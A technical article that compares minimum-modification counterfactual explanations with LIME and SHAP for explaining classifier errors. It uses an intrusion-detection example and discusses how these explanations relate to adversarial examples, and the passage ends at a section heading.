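# Explaining misclassifications: minimum-modification counterfactuals compared with LIME and SHAP

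## What an explanation of a misclassification has to answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph of a bird to one of 200 species. Most classifiers learn from examples whose classes people have recorded. Even accurate classifiers assign some inputs to the wrong class, and each such input is called a misclassification. Modern classifiers can have millions of internal variables, so reading the program rarely reveals why it made a particular error. Researchers have instead developed methods that explain a single output.

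Some of these methods search for the smallest change to the input that makes the classifier give the right answer. The result, a minimum-modification explanation, is a special case of the counterfactual explanation, which is a version of the input changed as little as possible to receive a different decision. Other methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature of the input, such as a word or a measurement, a weight for its part in the output. Two of these are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, 2016) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations, 2017). *P²CE* (2026), a paper on counterfactual methods, still lists both among the most widely used for explaining single outputs.

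### Score, decision and decision boundary

Suppose a company runs a monitoring program that checks many times a second whether a server is up. Each check opens a network connection that closes almost at once. The company also runs an intrusion detector, a classifier that sorts network connections into normal traffic and attacks. The detector misclassifies one of these harmless connections as a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with requests until it can no longer serve anyone else. This case is invented, but it resembles the errors that Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018) set out to explain in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*.

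The detector receives the connection as a list of features, *x*, such as how long the connection lasted, how many connections went to the same host, and which network service it used. From these it computes a score, *f(x)*, between 0 and 1, that estimates the probability of an attack. It classifies the connection as "attack" if *f(x)* is at least a threshold, τ, and as "normal" otherwise. For example, if the score is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the decision is "attack". A classifier with more than two classes usually computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The detectors that Marino and colleagues trained had three classes: normal traffic, denial of service, and probing, in which an attacker scans a network for weak points.

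The difference between score and decision matters for errors because people choose the threshold, partly by weighing the consequences of each kind of error. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on the security operations centres where analysts sift such alerts, points out that a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation are not equally harmful. A team that mainly fears missed attacks has reason to set a low threshold and accept more false alarms. If the company had set its threshold at 0.8, the monitoring check would have passed with the same score. The error therefore depends on both the score and the threshold, and an explanation of the score alone covers only part of it. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue on these grounds that explaining a model's prediction and explaining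 a system's decision are different tasks. Their example is a lender that grants credit to someone with a fairly high probability of default because the interest rate is high enough to make up for the risk.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches from one class to another. With two classes and a score that varies smoothly, these are the inputs whose score equals the threshold. The monitoring check lies on the attack side. Its distance from the boundary is the amount its features would have to change to reach it, which the score does not measure. A connection with a score of 0.9 can be closer to the boundary than one with a score of 0.6 if the score rises steeply between the boundary and the first connection.

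Minimum-modification explanations, LIME and SHAP are all post-hoc and local. Post-hoc explanations are derived from the trained model and leave it unchanged. Local explanations concern one input, whereas global explanations describe the model as a whole. Even a correct local explanation of one false alarm may not show how many other harmless connections the detector flags, or whether it flags them for the same reason.

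### Three questions about one error

An engineer who asks "Why did the detector flag this connection?" may want to know which features raised the wrong score, what change to the connection would have produced the right answer, or why the model learned to make this error. All three are reasonable readings of "why", but they require different evidence.

LIME and SHAP were built to show which features raised or lowered a score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can then judge whether to trust the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, also starts from the question of why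 a model makes a certain prediction. SHAP assigns each feature an importance value for that prediction. Both methods follow the same procedure whether the prediction is right or wrong.

Counterfactual explanations describe what would have had to be different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender who refuses an applicant a loan because of an annual income of £30,000, but would have granted it at £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, not the model's internal logic. Wachter and colleagues had people affected by automated decisions in mind, and the lender in their example may well have been right to refuse. Marino and colleagues narrowed the idea to errors by starting from a misclassified input and taking its true class as the target. Delaney, Pakrashi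 and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a round red postbox for a red traffic light. The explanation is that the car would not have made this mistake if the postbox had been square.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Suppose a feature attribution shows that the short duration and the large number of connections to the same host raised the attack score most. The engineer still does not know whether a longer duration alone would have let the connection pass, whether both features would have had to change, or whether changing both would still not have been enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make this point about a credit refusal in which income and loan amount carry the largest weights. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and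 user-experience specialists at IBM. One, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, found that LIME could identify a garment's boot cut as the reason for a forecast of poor sales, but could not show whether a skinny cut would have done better.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people explain things to each other, describes why-questions as contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why an event happened generally wants to know why it happened rather than some other, usually unstated, event. For a misclassification, the other event is a prediction of the true class, so the engineer wants to know why the detector predicted "attack" rather than "normal". A list of features that favour "attack" may be a poor answer, since a real attack could produce much the same list. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*,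 raise this complaint about image classifiers. An attribution map, which highlights the image regions that mattered most, may cover the whole bird both when the classifier correctly answers "Laysan albatross" and when it wrongly answers "frigatebird".

The remaining question, why the model learned to make the error, concerns training rather than the input. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) distinguish their work from earlier methods, including LIME, which explain how a fixed model arrives at a prediction. They ask where the model came from, and estimate how a prediction would change if a particular training example were missing or slightly different. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these two approaches feature attribution and data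 attribution, and add component attribution, which concerns the model's internal parts. They also argue that the three share most of their mathematics, so they differ more in subject matter than technique.

Minimum-modification explanations, LIME and SHAP all take the trained model as given, so none of them was built to explain how the model came to behave as it does, though they can provide a clue. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number happened to correlate with the diagnosis. If a feature attribution put weight on that number, a developer who knows that identification numbers do not cause disease would immediately be suspicious. The developer would still have to look at the data to confirm the suspicion.

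### Who knows the true class

Calling an output a misclassification presupposes that someone knows the right answer. A developer who tests a detector on recorded connections does know it, because each record carries a label. The developer can pick out the errors and, for each one, search for the smallest change that leads to the labelled class. (Labels are sometimes wrong. The developer may then be explaining an "error" in which the classifier was right.)

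An analyst who receives an alert, by contrast, still has to find out whether the connection is an attack. A program can compute a counterfactual explanation at that point, but its target can't be based on the true class. With two classes, the target is usually the opposite of the classifier's decision, as *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) describes. The paper itself deals with inputs that have missing values, where the classifier's decision on the full input is also unknown and the user specifies the target.

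With two classes, reversing a wrong decision always gives the true class. For the monitoring check, the ordinary counterfactual explanation is therefore also the minimum-modification explanation, though the analyst has no way of knowing this. For a real attack, the same search would find the smallest change that makes the detector miss the attack. In both cases the analyst reads a true sentence such as "had the connection lasted four seconds, the detector would have let it pass". A very small change shows that the decision was close, which is some reason to doubt it, but close decisions are often correct.

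With more than two classes, the analyst also has to choose a target class. Traffic wrongly labelled "denial of service" might really be normal or probing, and a classifier for 200 bird species leaves 199 alternatives to its answer. Liao and colleagues note that the model often doesn't have access to the contrasting outcome people have in mind, and suggest letting users state it. That helps users who have a firm expectation.

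LIME and SHAP can explain the score of whichever class the classifier chose, so they do not need the true class. Knowing it still helps when there are several classes, because LIME explains each one separately and a developer can compare the weights for the wrong class with those for the true one. Someone who does not know the true class would have to look through all the candidates, which Joung, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Probing Network Decisions*, consider laborious and open to that person's bias. They note that most explanation methods assume a known target, while in practice people often want explanations for unlabelled data. They propose training a second, smaller classifier to estimate from the first one's internal activity whether its decision is right, and then changing the input until the estimate moves towards "right". This removes the need for a label but replaces the true class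 with another classifier's estimate, which can also be wrong.

### Who asks for the explanation

The developer builds or maintains the classifier and wants to repair it. Marino and colleagues write for developers, and they regard understanding why a detector misclassified particular samples as the first step in debugging it. Developers have labels, access to the model and usually some time.

The analyst has to act on the classifier's decisions one at a time. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* describes analysts working under time pressure through a steady flow of alerts, many of them false, and becoming less attentive and consistent as a result. The analyst needs an explanation that helps them decide whether a particular alert is false.

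*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) calls the person affected by a decision the "data subject" and observes that this is sometimes the same person as the user. Wachter and colleagues list three aims that an explanation can serve for data subjects: understanding the decision, contesting it, and learning what to change to get a different result in future. The third aim can be a poor fit when the decision is a misclassification. In the network example, the affected person is the administrator whose monitoring program the company's security system now blocks. The administrator knows that the connection was harmless, possibly before the analyst does, so "harmless" is a natural target class for a counterfactual explanation. But an administrator who followed advice to make the connections last longer would be working around a fault in the detector, when contesting the alert might be the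 better remedy.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds managers, regulators and auditors to the people who may ask for an explanation, some of whom want proof that a system complies with legal or ethical standards. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, concludes that the right choice of method varies with what someone is asking, what evidence they have and how much harm a mistake would do. A single ranking of methods for everyone is therefore unlikely to be very useful.

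### Three criteria

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. For local methods, Ribeiro and colleagues require only that an explanation match the model's behaviour near the input, and accept that it may not match it elsewhere.

An explanation is actionable if someone can do what it suggests and doing so has the stated effect. Participants in the discussions behind *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) stressed that this depends on who receives the explanation. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a system that warns a man he has a high risk of heart attack. If the explanation is that the system would not have warned him if he were not male, it may be faithful, but he cannot act on it.

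User comprehension is what a person correctly understands about the model's behaviour after reading the explanation, including whether they can tell when the model is wrong. It also varies with the reader. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, a machine learning engineer may easily follow a small probabilistic network, while a layperson may be more comfortable with a short list of weighted features.

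## Searching for the smallest change that corrects the error

A developer who knows the true class of a misclassified input can search for the nearest input to which the classifier does assign that class. Marino and colleagues turned this search into an optimisation problem in 2018. Call the misclassified input *x₀* and its changed version *x̂*. The problem is to find the *x̂* that minimises

(x̂ − x₀)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x₀)

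while meeting two conditions. The classifier must give the true class a higher probability than any other class, and each feature of *x̂* must lie between the lowest and highest values that the feature takes in the training data.

The expression is a squared distance. The developer uses the matrix *Q*, a square grid of numbers, to set how much weight a change to each feature gets. If *Q* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the expression is the sum of the squared changes. If *Q* is diag(4, 1), with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a change to *x₁* counts four times as much as an equal change to *x₂*. *Q* must also be positive definite, which means that the expression is above zero for every change.

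The range condition rules out negative durations, for instance. It limits each feature separately, so *x̂* can still combine values that never occur together. Marino and colleagues therefore slightly overstate its effect when they write that it keeps the changed input inside the domain of the data distribution.

### How the distance measure affects the explanation

Suppose a detector computes the score 2*x₁* + *x₂* − 3 from two features and classifies a connection as an attack if the score is positive. A harmless connection with the features (2, 1) gets a score of 2, so the detector misclassifies it as an attack. To correct the error, a change has to lower the score by 2. Lowering *x₁* by one unit does this, and so does lowering *x₂* by two units. Infinitely many combinations of changes to both features also reach the decision boundary, so the smallest change depends on how we measure size.

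| Meaning of "smallest" | Change to (x₁, x₂) | Corrected input |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes (*Q* is the identity) | (−0.8, −0.4) | (1.2, 0.6) |
| Changes to x₁ cost four times as much (*Q* = diag(4, 1)) | (−0.5, −1) | (1.5, 0) |
| Fewest features changed | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Each corrected input has a score of exactly 0, which this detector treats as normal, so all three changes accurately describe what the detector would do. But a developer who blamed the feature that changed most would mainly blame *x₁* with the identity matrix and mainly *x₂* with diag(4, 1), and would not suspect *x₂* at all when minimizing the number of changed features. The detector and the error are the same in all three cases, so the different conclusions come only from the developer's choice of distance measure.

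When the score is linear and *Q* is diagonal, each feature's change is proportional to its weight in the score divided by its diagonal entry in *Q*. In the example, the weights are 2 and 1. With diagonal entries of 4 and 1, the ratios are 0.5 and 1, which gives the change (−0.5, −1).

The range condition can have the same effect as changing *Q*. If no training record had a value of *x₁* below 1.5, the search could lower *x₁* by only 0.5, and *x₂* would have to fall by 1 to correct the error. The result is again the change (−0.5, −1), this time with *Q* equal to the identity.

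The measured size of a change also depends on the feature's units. If a dataset records duration in milliseconds rather than seconds, the same change is a thousand times larger as a number, and its square a million times larger. Marino and colleagues avoid this by standardising the features, which means subtracting each feature's mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising is itself a choice about how heavily to penalise changes to each feature. It is equivalent to keeping the original features and dividing each squared change by the feature's variance, so a change of a given size is penalised less in features that vary widely in the training data.

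Wachter and colleagues showed the effect on real data in 2017, although they were explaining scores rather than errors. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, law school entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a predicted result slightly above average. They searched for the smallest change that would make the prediction exactly average, without changing the student's race. With plain squared distance, the grade average fell to 1.5 and the exam score hardly moved. For another student, the same method proposed a grade average of −1.6. When they divided by standard deviations, the first student's grade average stayed at about 3.0 and the exam score fell to 34. Plain distance favoured changes to the grade average because grade averages cover a much smaller range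 than exam scores.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe counterfactual search as a way of finding but-for causes. They define a but-for cause as a set of feature values that would have changed the decision if they alone had been different, provided no smaller set within it would have done so. In the two-feature example, *x₁* and *x₂* are each a but-for cause of the wrong decision, because changing *x₁* alone corrects the error and so does lowering *x₂* by 2. The pair is therefore not a but-for cause. A search that minimises squared distance still changes both features, because two moderate changes have a smaller sum of squares than one large change. Not every feature changed by such a search is therefore necessary to the correction.

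### What happens near the decision boundary

Deep-learning software usually minimises a function by gradient descent. It calculates how the function responds to a small change in each feature, takes a step in the direction that lowers the function fastest, and repeats. A strict condition such as "the true class must have the highest probability" does not fit easily into this procedure. Marino and colleagues therefore moved it into the function itself and minimised

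α · I(x̂) · H(x̂) + (x̂ − x₀)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x₀)

within the same range limits. *H* is the cross-entropy, which here equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. It is large when that probability is low and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 1. The scale factor α sets how much weight the cross-entropy has compared with the distance. *I* is an indicator that equals 1 while the classifier assigns *x̂* to a wrong class and 0 once it assigns the true one.

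Without the indicator, the search could keep lowering the function by making the classifier more certain of the true class, and *x̂* might end up well beyond the boundary. Marino and colleagues describe the indicator as a way to stop the modifications once the class is right, but it switches off only the first term. The distance term remains and pulls *x̂* back towards *x₀*.

Suppose the two-feature detector turns its score *s* into a probability of attack with the logistic formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and that *Q* is the identity. If α is 1, the pull of the distance term balances the push of the cross-entropy before *x̂* reaches the boundary. The search settles at about (1.39, 0.69), where the score is still 0.47 and the detector still reports an attack. In this example, α has to be above 1.6 for the search to cross the boundary.

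A large α instead makes *x̂* swing back and forth across the boundary. With α = 10 and a step size of 0.1, the first step from (2, 1) lands at about (0.24, 0.12), far past the boundary. The indicator is now 0, so the distance term acts alone and over the next three steps brings *x̂* back to about (1.10, 0.55), still on the normal side. One more step takes it to (1.28, 0.64), which the detector classifies as an attack, and the cross-entropy pushes it across again. Smaller steps make these swings narrower but do not end them. An implementation needs a rule for which point to return, such as the closest correctly classified point it has visited. The paper gives neither such a rule nor the values of *Q* and α.

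A neural network's decision boundary can also curve so that several points on it are each closer to the original input than the boundary points around them. Gradient descent may stop at one of these points and miss a closer one elsewhere. Finding an *x̂* with the right class proves that a change of that size can correct the error, but not that every smaller change would fail. Wachter and colleagues reduce this risk by starting the search several times from random points and keeping the best result.

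### Features that are categories

Some features, such as the network service a connection used, can't take intermediate values. Suppose one column of the data is 1 if the connection used the service called "private" and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent might lower this value from 1 to 0.6, at which point the detector predicts "normal", but a real connection can only have a 0 or a 1. Marino and colleagues therefore round *x̂* before they calculate the indicator. The 0.6 then still counts as 1, so the cross-entropy term continues to change *x̂* until the value rounds to 0 or some other change corrects the error. Rounding has no usable gradient, but the search doesn't need one because it never uses the gradient of the indicator.

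Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with race, which their data coded as 0 or 1. An unrestricted search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0, so they ran the search with race fixed at 0 and again at 1, then kept the closer result. This guarantees a valid category, but each additional categorical feature multiplies the number of runs.

### What the method showed about an intrusion detector

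Marino and colleagues tested their method on NSL-KDD, a public dataset of connection records for research on intrusion detection. NSL-KDD derives from an older dataset based on simulated traffic that the US defence research agency DARPA commissioned. Each record in the older dataset has 41 features and a label that marks it as normal or as a particular attack, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *KDD Cup 1999*. The University of New Brunswick, which published NSL-KDD, removed a huge number of redundant records from the older dataset, but cautions that the new version may still not perfectly represent real networks.

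The researchers used 124,926 records for training and 16,557 for testing. They trained a linear classifier, which reached an accuracy of 0.936 on the test records, and a neural network, which reached 0.955. The linear classifier therefore misclassified roughly 1,060 test records, and the network roughly 745.

To explain an error, they show the difference *x₀* − *x̂*, which is positive for features that were higher in the misclassified connection than in the corrected version. For a group of errors, such as all harmless connections flagged as denial of service, they average the differences. With the identity matrix, the error in the two-feature example would contribute (0.8, 0.4) to such an average, so both features would appear as too high.

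Averaging can hide changes that cancel out. If half the errors in a group need a longer duration and the other half an equally shorter one, the average change is zero and duration looks irrelevant. For a linear classifier under a given *Q*, the shortest path across the boundary has the same direction from every starting point, unless range limits or a third class interfere. The average then mostly reflects the classifier's weights and tells a developer little about how the misclassified connections differ from the rest. For a neural network, the direction can vary from one error to the next.

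The two classifiers gave similar results for harmless connections flagged as denial of service. The misclassified connections were shorter than their corrected versions, with fewer successful logins and more connections to the same host. A larger share of connections came from the same source port, and a smaller share went to different services. All the misclassified harmless connections had lasted zero seconds, and the search lengthened them. The invented monitoring check, which makes many very short connections to one server, would fit this pattern well.

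Among the categorical features, the search almost always changed the service. Most of the misclassified harmless connections used the "private" service, and Marino and colleagues conclude that the neural network treats this service as suspicious. When the detector instead mistook denial-of-service attacks for normal traffic, the attacks had lower error rates and more successful logins than their corrected versions.

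These findings give a developer something to investigate, but they do not show how often the detector correctly classifies connections with the same features. The paper compares the misclassified connections with their corrected versions, not with the harmless connections that the detector classified correctly. If most harmless connections last zero seconds and the detector passes nearly all of them, zero duration can be only part of the explanation.

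Marino and colleagues take the fact that the search never changed the protocol type as a sign that this feature is not relevant to the errors. This does not follow, and it is weaker than the paper's other inferences. In the two-feature example, the solution with the fewest changes leaves *x₂* alone, although *x₂* adds 1 to the wrong score and lowering it by 2 would also have corrected the error. Wachter and colleagues likewise warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, although one that changes race does show that the decision depended on it.

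Marino and colleagues judge their own explanations satisfactory because they match what an expert would consider typical of a denial-of-service attack. The paper does not compare the method with LIME or SHAP, or test whether developers or analysts understand the explanations or make better decisions with them. The researchers also plotted the misclassified connections with their corrected versions, and the two sets of points practically coincided. This indicates that the changes were small, as the method intends, but the changes that produce adversarial examples are small too, so a small correction is not necessarily meaningful.

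### Other ways to define the search

Wachter and colleagues minimise a different function:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x₀, x′)

Here *x′* is the changed input, *y′* is the score that the developer wants, and *d* is the distance. Wachter and colleagues start with a small λ, solve the problem, then raise λ and solve it again until the score is close enough to the target. In the two-feature example, with a target score of 0 and squared distance, λ = 1 gives the change (−0.67, −0.33) and a score of 0.33. With λ = 10, the change is (−0.78, −0.39) and the score is 0.04. The scores approach 0 but stay above it, so the detector would still call both changed inputs attacks. To change the decision, the developer has to set the target slightly below 0. For a model of diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues set a target score of 0.5 and report counterfactuals with a score of 0.51.

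For *d*, they recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. Using absolute changes tends to produce explanations in which only a few features differ, which are easier to read. In the two-feature example, only one feature changes. If both features have the same spread, that feature is *x₁*, which falls by 1. If *x₂* has three times the spread of *x₁*, lowering *x₂* by 2 gives a *d* only two-thirds as large as lowering *x₁* by 1, so the explanation attributes the error to *x₂* alone.

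A single counterfactual hides such alternatives. DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for several at once. For *k* counterfactuals *c₁* to *cₖ*, it minimises

(1/k) Σ loss(cᵢ) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x₀) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The diversity term is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance *D* apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + *D*)², which is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as *D* grows. For the two-feature detector, DiCE could return one correction that mainly lowers *x₁* and another that mainly lowers *x₂*, so the developer would see more than one way to correct the error.

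This moves the counterfactuals further from the original input. DiCE uses a hinge loss, which reaches zero only some distance beyond the boundary. If it used the two-feature score directly, the loss would reach zero at a score of −1. The shortest change that reaches that score is (−1.2, −0.6), which is 50% larger than the shortest change that reaches the boundary. After the search, DiCE can undo small changes to continuous features one at a time, as long as the new decision stays the same. In tests on four datasets about income, credit and bail, nearly all the counterfactuals received the desired class, but they were further from the original input than those from methods without a diversity term. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues later found that DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues disagree about which features matter most.

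All of these methods run a new search for each input. Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *FIMAP*, instead train a neural network, *g*, to produce the change directly. (An earlier version of the method had the name EMAP.) Training minimises the sum, over the whole dataset, of

H(x + g(x)) + λ|g(x)|²

where *H* is the cross-entropy for the class opposite to the one the classifier chose. For a misclassification with two classes, the opposite class is the true one. A second network imitates the classifier and supplies the gradients, so the method also works for classifiers that have none, such as random forests. On a simple artificial dataset, training took 53.5 seconds, after which the network produced 2,000 explanations in about a hundredth of a second.

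The network is fast, but no search checks its result for each input. On census data about income, the imitation agreed with the original classifier on 88% of test records, and the changes produced the opposite class for 85%. A developer who uses such a network to explain an error should run the changed input through the original classifier before relying on it. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues also had to decide how to compare a change of category with a change in a number, for instance whether a different marital status is a larger change than four more years of age. They penalized category changes heavily, because with a lower penalty the network changed so many categories that the explanations became uninformative. DiCE counts every change of category as a distance of 1.

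### Later tests on network traffic

Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, compared several of these methods on three newer intrusion datasets. For 1,000 attack connections from each, they searched for changes that would make a neural network classify the connection as normal. These were real attacks rather than false alarms, but the search is the same. A publicly available implementation of the method of Wachter and colleagues found almost no changes that altered the decision. DiCE found at least one for 99% of the connections in one dataset, 4% in another and all of them in the third.

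The paper does not establish why the older method failed. Its settings may be partly responsible, because a search would fail in this way if the distance term outweighed the prediction term, as in the two-feature example with α = 1. The DiCE results also need careful interpretation, because Galwaduge and Samarabandu describe DiCE as working by random perturbations, whereas the 2019 paper used gradient descent.

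The paper's own method was far more reliable. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic records, and steers it towards the class "normal". The faster of its two versions found a valid change for at least 99% of the connections in every dataset. However, it changed on average about 18 of 34 features in one dataset and 31 of 49 in another. In the second dataset, DiCE was just as successful and changed fewer than four features, but in the first it changed 33 of 34. A list of 31 changed features is not much help to a developer looking for the cause of an error, however realistic the corrected connection may be.

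Galwaduge and Samarabandu also criticise an earlier adversarial method for explaining misclassified traffic; their description matches the method of Marino and colleagues. They say it works only for samples already known to be misclassified and gives analysts no alternatives they could act on. The first limitation matters for analysts but hardly for developers with labelled test data.

Other recent work tries to make the search more dependable. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) adds constraints meant to keep counterfactuals stable, and reports better validity than the original DiCE but longer running times for some models. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review that still lists DiCE among current methods, also describes CFNOW, which first looks for any change that alters the decision, however large, and only then tries to improve it. Because of this order, a poorly chosen balance between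 distance and prediction cannot make the search end with a change that leaves the decision unaltered. The final change still depends on how the developer measures distance.

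## When the correcting change is only an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In one well-known case, an image classifier took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Attackers often find such inputs by searching for a small change that alters the classifier's decision, and counterfactual explanation methods run the same kind of search. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes both searches as one problem with the same form as that of Wachter and colleagues, which is to minimize the distance from the original input plus a weighted penalty for missing the desired output. The smallest change that corrects a misclassification might therefore be a pattern that alters this classifier's decision but means nothing to a person, in which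 case it would tell a developer little about the error.

Marino and colleagues adapted their method from research on adversarial attacks. They count it as a success that the corrected connections in their plot practically coincide with the misclassified ones, but the plot also fits the objection that the corrections are only adversarial perturbations. Two practically identical connections should get the same class, and here the detector classifies one as an attack and the other as normal. The plot cannot settle the question because it uses t-SNE, which maps records with many features onto a flat plot and places similar ones close together, but does not preserve distances. The plot therefore does not show how large a change is in seconds or number of connections.

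The average changes in the same experiment match expert knowledge of denial-of-service attacks, which is evidence that the corrections are not just noise. This suggests that the detector relies on sensible features, but not that the size of the changes is meaningful. If the search lengthened a connection by a few milliseconds, the correction would be in the right direction but still trivial. Adversarial changes can also follow a consistent pattern. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that these changes look like faint noise but are not random, because they carry the signature of a class that is absent from natural images.

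### Whether a correction can be an adversarial example

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different, even though one search can produce both. An adversarial example is an input the classifier gets wrong, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A digit classifier that never makes a mistake would still have counterfactuals, since a search starting from an image of a 3 could find a similar-looking 9, but it would have no adversarial examples.

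A counterfactual must also be the nearest input with a different class, while an adversarial example only has to lie within some distance ε that the attacker finds acceptable. Freiesleben considers this difference less essential than the one about misclassification, but gives an example of two changed loan applications that both succeed and differ only in the applicant's gender. If the explanation uses the more distant one, gender appears to be a cause of the refusal although it had no effect. Choosing the nearest input does not always prevent this, as the unnecessary second change in the two-feature example showed.

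Under these definitions, a misclassified input can itself be the adversarial example, and the correction undoes it, even though nobody attacked the detector. Suppose a slightly longer duration makes the detector classify the monitoring check as normal. The changed connection is still harmless, so the detector is now right, and the changed connection cannot be an adversarial example. The original connection is one, because it differs only slightly from the corrected version and the detector misclassifies it.

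A correction could be an adversarial example only if it also changed the true class, which very small changes rarely do. Freiesleben's definition does not apply to changed inputs that have no true class, such as a record whose values could never occur together.

The objection therefore has to concern the change, not the class of the result. A criterion that Freiesleben sketches for future work is more useful here. It defines an adversarial change as a small change to causally irrelevant features that unjustly influences the prediction. One of Freiesleben's examples is a loan applicant who gets the loan by claiming to have two more pets. By this criterion, a correction is suspect if the detector lets a harmless connection pass because of a feature unrelated to attacks. Applying the criterion requires causal knowledge, which Freiesleben concedes is extremely hard to get. For individual pixels,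 causal models may not even be the right description.

### Pixels and named features

Wachter and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2017. They called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but thought that attacks used unsuitable distance measures and produced images that could not occur in the real world. Browne and Swift reject both points. Wachter and colleagues preferred distances that lead to few changed features, but other researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel. Nobody would call that pixel an explanation. Adversarial images also still fool classifiers after someone prints and photographs them, so they can occur in the real world.

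Browne and Swift conclude that the difference between an explanation and an adversarial perturbation lies in what the changed features mean to people. "Your income was too low" is informative because people know what income is and whether it should affect a loan, whereas the redness of one pixel is not, even if changing it would turn "building" into "car". They suggest searching for changes to the classifier's internal features instead, provided that someone can work out what these represent. In their invented example, the classifier would have answered "car" if an internal unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They acknowledge that units with a clear meaning seem to be the exception. For example, researchers have found a single unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

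Freiesleben objects that meaningful features cannot define an explanation, because attacks on tabular data exist too. One such attack deliberately changes the features that experts consider irrelevant. Freiesleben still agrees that images are more prone to the problem, because the training data cover only a tiny part of the enormous number of possible images, and training images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest image that the classifier assigns to a different class therefore probably resembles nothing in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such images. Tabular data usually have fewer features with simpler relationships, so changing one or two of them is more likely to produce a realistic record.

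Network records are closer to the tabular case. Their features have names, so a developer who reads "longer duration, fewer connections to the same host" can judge whether the correction makes sense. The t-SNE map does not show these feature changes.

### How similar the two kinds of algorithm are

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms themselves. One pair consisted of the method of Wachter and colleagues and DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly takes the shortest step towards the decision boundary. For a linear score *f(x)* with weights *w* and a boundary at zero, the two methods make these changes:

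- Wachter and colleagues: −f(x) · w / (‖w‖² + μ)
- DeepFool: −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and μ is the weight on the distance term (the inverse of λ in Wachter and colleagues' formula). Both changes point in the same direction and differ only in length. In the two-feature example, DeepFool's change is (−0.8, −0.4), the smallest correction under plain squared distance. Wachter and colleagues' method gives a slightly shorter change, and the difference disappears as μ approaches zero.

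Neural network scores are not linear, so Pawelczyk and colleagues used a linear approximation around each input to prove upper limits on how far apart the results of the explanation and the attack can be. When the target score is at the boundary, the limit for DeepFool shrinks in proportion to the original score, so the methods agree most closely for inputs near the boundary. All results on three datasets about income, bail and credit stayed within the limits.

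They also ranked the features by how much each method changed them. For neural networks trained on the income and bail data, the average rank correlation between Wachter and colleagues' method and two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. A developer who used one of these attacks to look for the features behind an error would therefore usually get much the same ranking as from Wachter and colleagues' method.

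Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the output of attack algorithms with that of explanation algorithms, but did not check whether the changed records were misclassified or made sense to anyone. Their study therefore does not show that the answer is meaningless. On tabular data, an algorithm designed for attacks can return a sensible explanation.

### Keeping the correction close to real data

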